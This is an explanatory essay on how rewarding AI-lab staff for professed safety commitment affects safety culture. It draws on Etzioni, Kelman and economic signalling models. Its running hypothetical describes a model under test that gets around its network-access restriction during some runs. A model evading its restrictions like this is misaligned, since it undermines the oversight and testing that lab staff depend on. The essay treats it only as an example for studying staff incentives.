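# Does rewarding staff for professed commitment to a safety mission strengthen or weaken safety culture at AI labs?

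## What rewarding commitment means, and the kinds of compliance it can produce

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as AI labs, describe safety as part of their mission, and some reward staff for commitment to it. OpenAI has linked pay to its charter, and Anthropic puts applicants through a culture interview. These rewards could make a company safer, because people who care about a danger tend to look for it, and a company that hires and promotes them will have more people looking. But the same rewards could teach staff to talk as if they cared, and could make it risky for anyone to say that the company itself has become unsafe. No study seems to have tested this directly at an AI lab. The evidence comes from other workplaces, experiments and accident inquiries, and only partly applies to AI labs.

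An employer can directly reward only *professed commitment*, which is devotion to a mission as a person states or displays it, whether or not the person feels it. A manager can't see what an employee believes, and has to guess from what the employee says in a meeting or does about a deadline.

*Safety culture* here means the shared habits and beliefs that decide how an organisation treats danger, including whether people report bad news and whether anyone acts on it. *Beyond Compliance* (2016), a US Transportation Research Board report on offshore oil and gas, discusses conceptual problems in defining the term and uses nine characteristics of a robust safety culture. Our definition emphasises bad news because the people who first notice a problem with a system usually work close to it, while the people who decide whether to ship it usually don't. Review boards, release rules and emergency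 plans all depend on information that somebody has to hand over, often a junior person at a bad moment. Researchers who study organisations call this *voice*, which means raising a concern, criticism or suggestion with people who could act on it. A lab full of sincere believers would have a poor safety culture if they kept quiet, possibly worse than that of a lab of cynics who report every fault.

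### Where a reward can attach, and to what

A lab can reward commitment through hiring, through appraisal and promotion, or, without any policy, through informal standing, such as whose opinion colleagues seek and who gets invited to small meetings. Hiring for commitment mostly changes who works at the lab, and a good interview answer brings no further reward once the applicant has the job. *Values-based appraisal* means rating employees on how well they show stated values, with effects on pay or promotion. It happens every cycle, so employees always have a reason to keep displaying commitment. Informal standing works daily and comes largely from peers, and management can't simply abolish it.

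What the reward is for also matters. Statements of commitment take almost no effort, so they are easier to fake than acts that require a sacrifice, such as delaying one's own project over a worrying test. Results are hard to reward well because an accident that never happened leaves no trace, and rewarding a low incident count may encourage people not to report incidents. The examples below are illustrative and don't describe any particular lab.

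| | Statements | Costly acts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Interview answers about AI risk | Having left a better-paid job over a safety worry | Serious faults found in earlier work |
| Appraisal and promotion | A high rating for "living the mission" | Credit for delaying one's own launch | Credit for a flaw caught before release |
| Informal standing | Esteem for speaking well about the mission | Esteem for raising an unwelcome finding | Esteem for having been right about a past danger |

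Most of the worry about rewarding commitment concerns the table's column of statements. A scheme that paid only for flaws caught before release would have other problems, but it would give staff no reason to recite statements of commitment. An employee's warning that the lab is being reckless is hard to place anywhere in the table. The employee may be showing more commitment to the safety mission than anyone else in the room, but a manager may well score the warning as a lack of commitment to the lab.

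Suppose an engineer on a lab's evaluation team has to sign a form stating that a new model has passed its safety tests. In a few runs, the model got around a restriction on its network access. The team ran only the required number of tests because time was short, and the company has already announced the launch date. She signs. The signature looks the same whatever her motive, but her motive affects how she will behave at the next release if nobody is checking or if signing has become harder than refusing. Social scientists have developed several ways to classify such motives.

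### Etzioni on paying for what people believe

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni set out one of these in 1961. Etzioni, in *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations*, asked how organisations of every sort, from prisons to churches, get the people at the bottom to do what the people at the top want. By "compliance" he meant both halves of that relation: a person's acting on a directive that someone else's power supports, and the person's attitude to that power. (Other authors use the word more narrowly, as will appear.)

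He sorted power into three kinds by the means that back it. Coercive power rests on physical sanctions, including confinement, or the threat of them. Remunerative power rests on control over material rewards such as wages and benefits. Normative power rests on symbolic rewards such as esteem, prestige, ritual and acceptance. He called people's attitudes to an organisation "involvement" and placed them on a scale from intense hostility to intense devotion. Alienative involvement is at the hostile end, moral involvement is at the devoted end, and calculative involvement is the mild zone between them, either slightly negative or slightly positive.

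Three kinds of power and three kinds of involvement give nine combinations. Etzioni held that three of these are far more common than the other six, because each pairs a kind of power with the involvement it tends to produce, and such pairs work better. Coercion goes with alienation, as in a prison; pay with calculation, as in most businesses; and normative power with moral involvement, as in a church. He thought organisations drift towards these pairs as far as their surroundings allow.

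The engineer's signature could reflect any of the three kinds of compliance. Under coercion, she would sign to avoid physical harm or confinement and would resent whoever made her. No ordinary company has coercive power in Etzioni's sense, because the threat of dismissal is a threat to her income and so falls under pay. If her involvement is calculative, she signs because her bonus depends on the launch, and she would refuse just as readily if refusing paid better. If it is moral, she signs because she believes in the lab and wants the respect of people she admires there, though she might refuse if she thought the mission required it.

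*Normative control* is directing employees by shaping what they believe and feel, instead of by orders or pay alone. The ethnographer Gideon Kunda took the idea from Etzioni and used it to study an American company. *Cultural control and the "culture manager"* (Grugulis, Dundon and Wilkinson, 2000) quotes Kunda's definition, in which employees act for the company out of inner commitment and identification with its goals, and receive symbolic rewards in return for a moral orientation towards it.

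Etzioni's most relevant claim for AI labs is that when an organisation relies on two kinds of power at once, over the same people, "they tend to neutralize each other". Force makes people so hostile that appeals to conscience fail, which he gave as one reason why traditional prisons rarely rehabilitate anyone. He thought pay had a similar effect on appeals to ideals. As evidence he cited a study by the sociologist Robert Merton of a very successful drive to sell US war bonds, fronted by the singer Kate Smith. The scripts appealed to patriotism and sacrifice and left out the argument that bonds were a sound investment. Merton asked 978 people whether it was a good idea to give things to people who bought bonds. Half opposed such inducements on principle, and many of the rest approved of them only for *other* people, who might not buy otherwise.

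This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because Merton recorded only what people thought of premiums. Showing that premiums reduce sales would have required offering them to some buyers and not others, then comparing how many bonds each group bought. Economists and psychologists have since studied a similar effect to Etzioni's called *crowding out*, in which attaching a reward to an act weakens a person's own motive for doing it. Etzioni described interference between an organisation's methods rather than a change in one person's motives, but a lab that rewards belief would have reason to worry about either.

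Etzioni himself also made the opposing case. An organisation that controls more of what a person needs has more total power over that person, even if some of it is wasted. A church has more power over its priest, whom it both inspires and pays, than over a parishioner whom it only inspires. Some apparent neutralisation may also come from people's sense that a certain kind of power is illegitimate in a particular setting, so economic pressure may work badly in a religious body whatever else the body does. And some organisations use two kinds of power heavily with little waste because they keep the two apart. He concluded that the tendency to specialise surely exists, but that nobody had yet established how far it extends or why.

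A church pays a stipend to a priest who believes, but it does not normally raise the stipend when the sermons become more fervent. Most salaries at AI labs are like that stipend, and Etzioni's argument gives little reason to object to them. Values-based appraisal ties pay to displays of belief, so the lab uses both money and ideals to influence the same person about the same thing instead of keeping the two separate. Etzioni also noted that pay is partly wasted on highly committed people, since they would work well for symbolic rewards alone. A bonus for devotion would therefore have its main effect on people who are less committed.

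On this account, hiring people who already care about safety works better than rewarding staff for saying they do. Etzioni listed changes in recruitment criteria among the ways an organisation can alter its members' involvement, so a lab that hires such people can rely on normative power without paying anyone to believe in the mission. But a job at a leading lab is itself a large reward, and applicants can easily tell what the interviewer hopes to hear.

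A British software consultancy that Grugulis and colleagues visited in 1998 counts against any strong form of the neutralisation claim. The firm employed about 150 people and a "culture manager", who had a budget of £250,000 for the year they describe. The researchers found that recruitment, pay and the design of the work supported the company culture and mattered at least as much as the social events. Staff seemed content, and 89% said they were fully committed to the company. But that answer is itself professed commitment, and it came from people with interesting, well-paid jobs in a fast-growing firm. The culture was also about loyalty and hard play, and the firm was not asking staff to believe anything about danger that might one day conflict with its own plans.

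One limit of Etzioni's scheme is that he built it for what he called lower participants, people with little power in the organisation, and thought that organisations differ much less in how they treat their higher ranks. The engineer with the form is probably a lower participant, but a senior researcher at an AI lab, with equity and several rival offers, is not obviously one.

### Kelman on what lies behind agreement

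Etzioni's categories describe the relationship between an organisation and its members. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman studied what happens to opinions that individuals adopt under influence, starting with a doctoral experiment on rewards for agreeing.

In *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, Kelman (1953) studied 246 seventh-graders, nearly the whole grade at a junior high school in New Haven. Most of them preferred comics about fantastic heroes to comics about the jungle. A visiting adult argued to each class that jungle comics were better reading for younger children, and the pupils then wrote short essays giving their own views. Kelman promised one group nothing for agreeing with the speaker. He promised the other two groups a reward for agreeing, but told one that only a few would get it and the other that everyone who agreed would. The pupils filled out questionnaires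 about their opinions a day or two before the talk and about a week after it. A different adult ran those sessions so that the pupils would not connect them with the talk.

The assured reward produced the most agreement in the essays. The uncertain reward produced the most attitude change on the questionnaires, even among children whose essays had disagreed with the speaker, as Kelman recalled in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). The instructions also differed, so the result can't be attributed to the reward alone. Kelman told the uncertain group plainly that they could write the opposite, and spoke to the assured group as though everyone would go along. Children's attitudes to comic books are also weak evidence about adult engineers and AI risk. Still, the design comes close to the central worry about labs, which is that the rewards that get the most people to say the right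 thing may not change the most minds.

Kelman's explanation was that people also talk to themselves while they say what someone wants them to say. The new view tends to spread to other situations if they supply arguments in its favour, but not if they grumble and look for exceptions. He expected people to supply supporting arguments when they think well of whoever is asking, when the request suits their own needs, and when they feel they have a choice. He expected them to grumble under high pressure. Many people who join a safety-minded lab presumably like its leaders and share its aims, so a modest reward might do them no harm, or might even help, but a rating that decides someone's pay sounds more like high pressure.

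Kelman soon found the contrast between public statements and private acceptance too simple. It did not fit reports of religious and ideological converts, or of prisoners who had gone through "thought reform" in China. These people had really changed their beliefs, but the new beliefs were not integrated with their other values and depended heavily on outside support. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, therefore distinguished three processes. Sereno and Mortensen (1970), in *Foundations of Communications Theory*, reprint his 1961 article, which defines them most fully.

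*Compliance*, in Kelman's narrow sense, is going along with someone to get a favourable reaction from them, either a specific reward or general approval. One of his examples is a person who is careful to express only "correct" opinions in order to join a group or avoid losing a government job. The person learns to say what is expected in certain situations, whatever he privately thinks. If he privately disagrees with an organisation's values but pretends to share them in order to survive or advance there, researchers call the pretence a *facade of conformity*.

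*Identification* is adopting a group's views because one values belonging to the group. (Kelman included relationships with a single person, such as a friend or a role model.) People who identify with a group believe what they say, and say it even when nobody is watching, but the belief influences them only when they are thinking of themselves as members. Kelman described such opinions as encapsulated, meaning separate from the person's other values.

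*Internalization* is holding a value as one's own, so that one acts on it even when unobserved and unrewarded. People internalize a view because it fits values they already have or helps them solve a problem. They usually adapt it in the process, as when someone alters an expert's advice to suit their own situation, and Kelman thought internalized behaviour was generally more idiosyncratic and flexible than the other kinds. A lab that screens for commitment may therefore prefer an applicant who repeats what is on its website to one who has thought carefully about AI risk, because the more thoughtful applicant may express the view oddly and disagree with the lab on several points.

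If the engineer is complying, she thinks the testing was thin but signs because her manager will notice if she holds up the launch. If she identifies with the lab, she signs because she believes that people there, herself included, are careful and have examined the model. She feels no conflict, though she may be less certain away from work, when an old friend asks about the odd runs. If she has internalised a concern for safety, she judges the odd runs by that concern and may sign or refuse.

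She may still sign off on a doubtful release because she sincerely believes the world will be safer if her lab stays ahead of less careful ones. Kelman refused to equate internalization with rationality. He counted as internalization even the case of an authoritarian who adopts racist attitudes because they fit a paranoid view of the world. A person with real commitment will act on a value but may still misjudge the danger, so commitment can't replace colleagues who are free to disagree.

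To test the scheme, Kelman went to Morgan State College in Baltimore, where Black first-year students each heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. By Kelman's later account, the speakers differed in the kind of power they had over a listener. One seemed to control things the students needed, another seemed like someone they would want a continuing relationship with, and a third seemed expert and trustworthy. The fourth, used for comparison, was low in all of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires on their own views. They answered the first with the speaker fresh in their minds and able to see their answers, the second with the speaker still in mind but unable to see the answers, and the third when neither was true.

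The results matched his predictions. Students who had heard the speaker with control over resources showed a change of opinion only when that speaker could see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed a change whenever they had the speaker in mind, whether or not the speaker could see their answers. Those who had heard the credible speaker showed a change on all three questionnaires.

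Kelman's experiment used a single recording on a single issue, which is very different from years of employment. The speaker didn't pay the students, and they had no career to lose. The method carries over best. Kelman found the differences by asking the same people similar questions while changing who could see the answers, and anyone who had read only the first questionnaire would have missed them. He argued that predicting people's later actions requires some knowledge of how deep a change of attitude goes. A lab that asks its staff about the mission in an appraisal has, in effect, only the first questionnaire.

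The leaders of a lab will often have all the kinds of power that Kelman gave to separate speakers. They set pay, many employees admire them, and they may be leading experts on AI risk. The same speech about the mission could produce compliance in one listener, internalization in another, and some of each in a third. Kelman stressed in the reprinted article that the processes rarely occur in pure form.

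The content of the leaders' speech may also matter. In an experiment Kelman published in 1960 and described again in 2006, people heard a recorded message in favour of a new science education programme. In one version, groups the listeners looked up to supported the programme and groups they disliked opposed it. Another version explained how the programme would further the value of personal responsibility. Listeners who heard about the value formed opinions that depended less on having the speaker in mind, were more flexible, and carried over more easily to other issues. "People like us take safety seriously" resembles the first version, while an explanation of how a particular failure could hurt people is closer to the second.

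Kelman's scheme has lasted reasonably well. *Attitude change* (Wood, 2000) observed that theories of why people change their attitudes or resist change seemed to be converging on a three-way distinction, and cited Kelman's 1958 article as an early version. The fit is loose, and Kelman himself said that his processes do not clearly match the dual-process models of attitude change that later became prominent.

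### Following a rule and following its purpose

Kelman asked why people go along with something, and safety researchers have asked how well they then do it. *More to safety compliance than meets the eye* (Hu, Yeo and Griffin, 2020) divides compliance with workplace safety rules into deep and surface forms. Dr Casey, a safety specialist quoted in the software vendor Donesafe's blog post *Rethinking Compliance*, describes surface compliance as going through the motions, such as filling in a checklist without engaging with its safety purpose. Deep compliance is understanding why the procedure exists and following it with care. In what follows, *surface compliance* applies to stated values as well as rules. It means doing what shows that a rule or value is followed, without pursuing its purpose.

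Hu and colleagues surveyed workers whose jobs involved following safety procedures, in two waves. Deep compliance was associated with fewer accidents, injuries and near misses, and surface compliance with more. Workers who saw management as committed to safety reported more deep compliance and less surface compliance. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, surface compliance did not depend on whether workers thought they would be punished for breaking the rules. Workers who expected punishment did, however, report more deep compliance.

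These are correlations. A badly run site could produce both box-ticking and injuries without either causing the other, and two waves of a survey can't rule that out. Still, the finding on punishment is worth comparing with Etzioni and Kelman, because it is evidence against the simple view that outside pressure produces only a show of compliance. A possible reason is that workers were punished for breaking safety rules, which somebody can check, rather than for lacking enthusiasm. The study did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a lab might get careful work by strictly enforcing its testing rules, and mere professions of commitment by grading its staff on devotion.

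The engineer's form asks whether the team ran the network-access test. They did, so with surface compliance she truthfully ticks the box and signs. With deep compliance she asks what the test is for, sees that it was meant to catch a model getting round its restrictions, as this one did, and either holds the form back or writes the finding on it where the decision-makers will read it. How well she does the job depends only partly on her motive. A sincere believer can tick boxes at the end of a long week, and someone who cares only about the salary can test thoroughly if the manager checks thoroughly. Motive matters a great deal more when nobody can check thoroughly, which is common at the edge of AI research, where the person running a test may be one of very few who understand it.

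A stated value is also easier to satisfy superficially than a rule, because "cares about the mission" doesn't require any specific action, whereas a rule at least requires staff to do something definite, such as run a test. Except on the rare occasions when acting on the value means giving something up, staff show that they care mainly by talking about it.

### Three tests for telling commitment from conformity

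Kelman held that compliance lasts only while the influencing person can see the behaviour and controls a reward, that identification lasts while the relationship is in mind and satisfying, and that internalised behaviour appears whenever the value is relevant. Two tests for telling these apart follow directly from his account. The first is how people behave when unobserved, and the second is how they behave after the reward is withdrawn. A third test, how they behave when it requires sacrifice, depends on a further inference that someone who acts for a reward should stop when the sacrifice outweighs it. Kelman's experiment at Morgan State bears only on the first test, so the entries below for the other two are predictions from his theory.

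| What lies behind the display | When nobody is watching | When it is costly | After the reward ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Stops | Stops once the cost exceeds the reward | Stops |
| Identification | Continues while the person feels part of the group | Survives a loss of money better than a loss of belonging | Continues until the person leaves or the group changes its view |
| Internalization | Continues | Often continues, though other values can outweigh it | Continues |

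Watching people who think they are unwatched will expose a facade of conformity. It won't distinguish someone who identifies with the group from someone who has internalised the value, since both carry on as before. This distinction probably matters most for a lab, because people who identify with the group take their concern for safety from it, and will come to feel that a release is fine if the group does.

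What people give up for safety can distinguish these kinds of commitment, provided it is the right sacrifice. An engineer who gives up a bonus to rerun a test has shown that money isn't her motive. But her colleagues may admire her for it, and someone who identifies with the group would gladly give up a bonus for that admiration. It is more telling when she sacrifices her colleagues' regard by telling a team she likes, two days before the launch, that their model isn't ready. A single failure to speak up doesn't prove much about whether she cares. Kelman expected internalised opinions to compete with a person's other concerns and sometimes to lose, and an engineer with a family and a work visa may care a great deal about safety and still sign off on the launch.

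Removing a reward can show how it affected people's motives. Suppose that a lab stops rating staff on mission commitment and then counts how often they report faults without prompting. If they report as often as they did under the rating, the habit had become their own or never depended on the rating. If reports fall back to the level from before the rating began, the extra reports depended on the reward. If reports fall below that level, the rating damaged a motive that staff already had, as crowding out would predict. The comparison needs a count from before the rating began, and few organisations would think to make one.

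Employers usually assess commitment in ways that meet none of these conditions. In a hiring interview, the applicant is under observation, a good answer requires no sacrifice, and the reward is yet to come. An annual appraisal is much the same. Dissent comes closer, since an employee who tells the leadership that a release is unsafe can expect to lose favour and has no prospect of a bonus for it. But dissent isn't conclusive evidence of commitment. Some people object out of rivalry or a grudge, and those who object publicly may be rewarded with esteem from critics outside the lab.

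## Economic models of rewarding professed belief

Economists have modelled in some detail the problem a manager faces in judging whether dissent comes from commitment or from a grudge. In these models, one person knows something about herself, another has to infer it from her words or actions, and she knows he is doing so. The models leave out most of what goes on in a workplace, but they make it easy to see which assumption a conclusion depends on. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative and don't come from any lab.

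### When a profession of commitment is informative

Suppose a lab promotes anyone who professes commitment to safety, and promotion is worth 30 units to everybody. Believers lose nothing by professing, because they are saying what they think. Unbelievers have to learn the arguments and keep up the act, an effort equivalent to losing 10 units. They still gain 20 overall, so they profess too, and the manager can't tell from what people profess who believes it. If the effort were equivalent to losing 40 units, unbelievers would be 10 worse off by professing, so they would stay quiet and anyone who professed would be a believer.

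A test of belief works only if faking costs more than promotion is worth, so a lab can spoil a good test by making promotion more valuable. If promotion becomes worth 50, say because the company's shares have risen, unbelievers will profess belief even though faking it costs them 40.

In intermediate cases, only some unbelievers profess belief. Suppose 60% of staff are believers, and the manager promotes each person with a probability equal to her estimate that the person is a believer. If faking costs 25, unbelievers will profess until it is barely worthwhile, which happens when 30% of them do. Professing then raises the manager's estimate from 60% to 83%, and one in six people who profess is faking.

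The cost of faking a spoken statement is probably nearer 10 than 40, and paid coaching for culture interviews lowers it further. To raise it to 40, a lab would need a task that believers do willingly and other people hate, perhaps a year of tedious testing work that leads to no publications. A long reading list that bores everyone equally wouldn't work, because it would select for patience or for wanting the promotion badly. Even a test that is hard to fake can't separate Kelman's internalisers from his identifiers, since neither group is faking.

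Staying silent becomes risky once nearly everyone professes commitment to the mission. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, distinguish the honour people gain by doing something admirable from the stigma of not doing it. Stigma matters more when only a few people have very low commitment and good excuses for abstaining are rare. Each person who joins in then makes the remaining abstainers look worse, which pushes more people to join. If people care enough about their reputations, the same group could settle on everyone taking part or on nobody doing so. Talking about the mission at a safety-minded lab seems to fit this description fairly well. If so, two labs with equally committed staff could differ greatly in how much their staff talk about safety.

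### Whether dissent counts for or against the dissenter

Suppose someone tells the manager that a release is unsafe. She again starts out thinking that 60% of staff are committed, and promotes the person with a probability equal to her updated estimate that they are committed. How the dissent changes her estimate depends on which staff she expects to dissent.

Suppose she has a staff of 100, of whom 60 are committed, and expects 20% of the committed staff and 40% of the others to object in a given year. That gives 12 committed dissenters and 16 others, so committed people make up 43% of those who object and 67% of those who keep quiet. Speaking up therefore lowers a person's chance of promotion by 24 percentage points, an expected loss of about 7 when promotion is worth 30. If she instead expects 40% of the committed staff and 20% of the others to object, committed people make up 75% of those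 who object and 53% of those who keep quiet. Speaking up then raises a person's chance of promotion by 22 percentage points, an expected gain of about 6.6.

| Committed staff expected to dissent | Others expected to dissent | Estimate after dissent | Estimate after silence | Effect of dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0.43 | 0.67 | loses 7.1 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.53 | gains 6.6 |
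| 40% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.56 | gains 3.1 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | no effect |

Only the manager's expectations differ from row to row. The warning could be worded identically in each, and she could be equally rational and equally keen to promote committed people. A lab that sincerely rewards commitment to safety can therefore punish people for raising safety concerns without anyone intending it.

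The economist Glenn Loury gave one reason why a manager might expect committed people to dissent less, in an argument that Morris (2001) quotes and builds on in *Political Correctness*. The people most faithful to a community's values are mostly also those who most want to stay in good standing there. If the community shuns people who say offensive things, faithful members will avoid saying them, so a listener who hears such a thing has reason to think the speaker less faithful. The expectation that faithful members will avoid such remarks is therefore part of why they avoid them.

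But it is also somewhat unstable. If dissent lowers a person's payoff by 7, people who care only about promotion won't dissent, so a manager who could rule out grudges and similar motives should take an objection as evidence of commitment.

Managers who learn this lesson give uncommitted staff a reason to fake dissent too, when objecting gains 6.6. By the time 30% of uncommitted staff object, the gain has fallen to about 3.1, and if faking an objection has no downside, they will go on until they object as often as committed staff do. The manager then can't use dissent to tell who is committed. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, study the reverse of the problem Morris analyzed, starting from the observation that professionals and experts often say things that seem politically incorrect.

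Staff who object for show will probably choose small matters, or faults that the leadership already plans to fix. An objection that threatens a launch date is harder to explain as a career move, so a manager could learn more from what people object to than from how often they object.

### Morris on advisers who want to be heard

The staff in these examples care about promotion, but Morris showed that honest people may shade their advice even if they care only about good decisions. In his model, an adviser sees a clue about a question with two possible answers, and the clue is right more than half the time. She advises a decision maker, he decides what to do, and the right answer is then revealed. A good adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always pushes in the same known direction. He can't tell which kind he has, so he revises his opinion of her after each round,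 before they play again with a new question.

Suppose a lab's leaders worry about staff who would release anything. They think there is a 60% chance that an adviser is good. Good advisers are right three times in four, and bad advisers always recommend release. If an adviser recommends release and is wrong, Morris's formula lowers the leaders' trust in her from 60% to 27%. If she is right, their trust still falls, to 53%, because a bad adviser would also have recommended release. If she recommends holding the model back, their trust rises to 100%, whether or not she is right.

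A good adviser who thinks the model is safe therefore has a reason to advise against release, and the reason can be entirely public-spirited. She expects to have valuable advice about later, bigger decisions, and she wants the leaders to listen to it. But as good advisers advise against release more often, the leaders learn less from that advice. Advising release also becomes more damaging to an adviser's reputation, so bad advisers have less reason to do it. Morris proved that if the later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the leaders learn nothing from anyone's advice.

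The bias that leaders fear determines which statements are risky for staff. If leaders fear carelessness, staff will overstate danger, and sensible leaders will discount their warnings. If leaders fear people who are hostile to the company and want to stop everything, the numbers above apply in reverse, and an accurate warning lowers trust in the person who gives it from 60% to 53%. Leaders who reward commitment to "the mission" might have either fear, and perhaps both exist in different departments of the same lab. Overstating danger is also a safety problem, because leaders who can't believe either reassuring or alarming reports don't know which of their models are dangerous.

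Morris listed several changes to his model that could make advisers more honest. His advisers have only soft information, meaning judgements that they can't prove. If an adviser had hard information, which she could prove afterwards, she would be safe telling the truth, and concern for her reputation would even encourage it. A log of a model getting round its network restriction is hard information, while a feeling that the model behaved oddly is soft. The decision maker also can't commit in advance to rewarding advisers who turn out to be right, although Morris expected that he generally would if he could. Finally, an adviser who likes telling the truth, even when nobody believes her, is more likely to be able to distinguish herself from bad advisers.

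The assumption that the truth always comes out doesn't suit AI labs well. If leaders heed a warning and cancel a release, nobody may ever learn whether the warning was right, so a scheme that pays for accurate warnings would fail to reward some of the best ones.

The model also shows how paying attention to reputations can help. Bad advisers sometimes give better advice to look good, which Morris called the discipline effect, and the decision maker may learn which advisers are good or bad, which he called the sorting effect. These benefits have to be weighed against the loss from good advisers' self-censorship, and any of the three effects can be the largest. Morris also noted that advisers are certain to withhold everything only when the present decision matters relatively little. This is reassuring when people can tell in advance which decisions are important, but an engineer who has seen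 a few odd test runs usually can't.

### Yes men

Morris's adviser is afraid of looking biased, but the workers in Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) conform because their employer is trying to make them work hard. The firm can't measure the work objectively, so it relies on a supervisor's judgment. To judge whether a worker has studied a question properly, the supervisor can compare the worker's answer with her own opinion, since two people who have looked carefully tend to agree. But if agreement brings higher pay, the worker also gains by guessing what the supervisor thinks and reporting that.

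Workers can conform to their managers' views even when neither is vain or timid. Prendergast found that this conformity makes firms inefficient even when workers don't mind risk, and that it is likely to make decision-making more centralised. Firms may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort for more honesty.

Values-based appraisal relies on the kind of judgement Prendergast had in mind. A criterion such as "shows sound judgement about safety" has no objective measure, so the appraiser is likely to ask whether the employee's judgement resembles her own. An employee who finds a danger the appraiser has missed will then seem to have poor judgement. This is most worrying for new kinds of risk, because the appraiser is most likely to be wrong about those.

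The trade-off between hard work and honest reports may be avoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a firm can get both with optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts. Prendergast's result is therefore better read as a warning about the contracts firms actually write than as proof that every reward corrupts advice. That warning applies to a rating for "lives the mission" on an annual form, which is far from an optimal contract.

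### Kuran on agreement that collapses

Staff also watch each other. The economist Timur Kuran used the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. A facade of conformity is the same sort of behaviour inside an organisation. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's book, explains it with a scale of opinion from 0 to 100. Someone whose true preference is 30 gets the most intrinsic utility if the group chooses 30. He also gets expressive utility, the satisfaction of being true to himself, from publicly choosing 30. But his reputational utility is highest at whatever position brings the best response from other people. If that is 80, he has to weigh that satisfaction against his reputation. In a large group, his own statement will hardly affect the outcome, so his intrinsic preference gives him little reason to state his true view.

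In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran sought to explain why revolutions surprise people. He argued that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems unshakeable can lose its support after a trivial event.

A small change can set off open dissent at a lab. In a hypothetical team, ten engineers privately think a release is unsafe. One will say so alone, two will say so once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine others. At first only one engineer speaks, so the leadership sees a single malcontent, and a survey that recorded names would find 90% support for the release. Then one of the two engineers who needed two others becomes slightly bolder and needs only one. She speaks, which brings in the next engineer, and soon all ten have objected, though hardly anyone's opinion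 of the release has changed.

Rewards for professed commitment raise these thresholds because they make honesty more damaging to a person's reputation. On this account, a lab could have very high professed commitment and a large hidden opposition, and its leaders would have no warning. But an outbreak of dissent isn't necessarily sincere either. Kuran (1990) observed that someone who joins a riot may not want a change of government, and may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Similarly, the last few people to sign a staff petition could be signing only because they think it risky not to.

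In Kuran's model, people know that they are pretending. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who sincerely deny bad news, because they prefer to feel hopeful about the future and can choose how to interpret and remember what they learn. Denial spreads from person to person when it harms others in the group, and limits itself when it benefits them. Protecting dissenters would help with the pretence Kuran describes but wouldn't do much about this denial, because people in denial have no hidden objection to voice.

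### The case for hiring people who share the mission

The case on the other side concerns effort. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) studied organisations such as schools, charities and public agencies, whose staff care about what the organisation does. In their model, an employer hires a worker for a project, and the worker's effort is the probability that it succeeds. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for success. Some workers also benefit personally from success if they share the employer's mission.

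The worker's effort equals the bonus plus what success is worth to the worker. When workers have poor alternatives, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker, so the best bonus is zero when both value success equally. If success is worth 0.6 to the employer and nothing to the worker, the best bonus is 0.3, and the project succeeds 30% of the time. If success is instead worth 0.3 to the worker, the best bonus falls to 0.15 and the success rate rises to 45%.

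Employers have to pay more when workers have better outside options, but a worker who shares the mission will still accept a smaller bonus, with the reduction equal to the value she places on the mission. The most committed organisations may therefore have both the smallest bonuses and the hardest-working staff. This is a serious argument for labs to hire people who share their mission. It also agrees with Etzioni's view that extra pay is partly wasted on the most committed staff.

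Two assumptions limit what a lab can take from this. Besley and Ghatak treated workers' types as "perfectly observable", which removes the problem in the signalling examples. A lab that hires on professed commitment benefits from matching only to the extent that applicants are telling the truth. Low pay could help by deterring people who are there for the money, but leading AI labs don't pay badly. The model also assumes that workers only supply effort towards success, so it has no role for someone who reports that the project is dangerous. If staff believe their lab's mission is to build powerful AI before a less careful rival does, good matching will make them work harder at building it, but it isn't obvious that they will also look harder for reasons to stop.

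One drawback Besley and Ghatak noted is that matched organisations tend to be conservative, because a change that benefits the employer may demotivate staff who joined for the old mission. For a safety mission this might be an advantage, since a lab that relaxed its standards would lose effort from the people who cared about them. They also noted that an employer can recruit on one mission and then drift towards another, which makes motivated people harder to recruit, and they suggested trustees to safeguard the mission. They took motivation as given and left open whether an employer's actions could strengthen or weaken it. In later slides, *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, Besley and Ghatak (2016) added a process of socialisation that can change the mix of motivated and selfish workers over time.

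### How a reward can weaken the motive behind an act

Etzioni thought that pay and appeals to ideals interfere with each other, but he couldn't say why. Bénabou and Tirole proposed two mechanisms for crowding out, both of which depend on what people infer from a reward.

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003) models what workers infer from an employer's decision to offer a bonus. A manager often knows more than the worker about how pleasant or worthwhile a task is, and has more reason to offer a bonus when she expects the worker to be reluctant. Workers understand this, so a bonus makes the task seem less appealing. Suppose an engineer values a safety audit at 12 and puts the burden of effort and boredom at 10. She would do it without a bonus. Her manager offers a bonus of 5, so she concludes that audits must be worse than she thought and raises her estimate of the burden to 15. She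 does this audit because 12 plus the bonus of 5 is more than 15. Next quarter there is no bonus, and she declines because 12 is less than 15.

A lab that introduces a bonus for commitment might similarly suggest to its staff that management doubts their commitment. But in Bénabou and Tirole's model, a reward weakens motivation in this way only if the manager knows something the worker doesn't and is more willing to offer the reward when that information is unfavorable. If she is more willing to offer it when the information is favorable, the reward strengthens motivation. An experienced safety researcher who already knows how committed she is has less to infer from a bonus than a new graduate does.

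They also warned that a simple comparison may suggest that rewards reduce effort even when they are increasing it, because managers offer the largest rewards where they expect the least cooperation. Anyone who compares labs that reward commitment with labs that don't would face the same difficulty.

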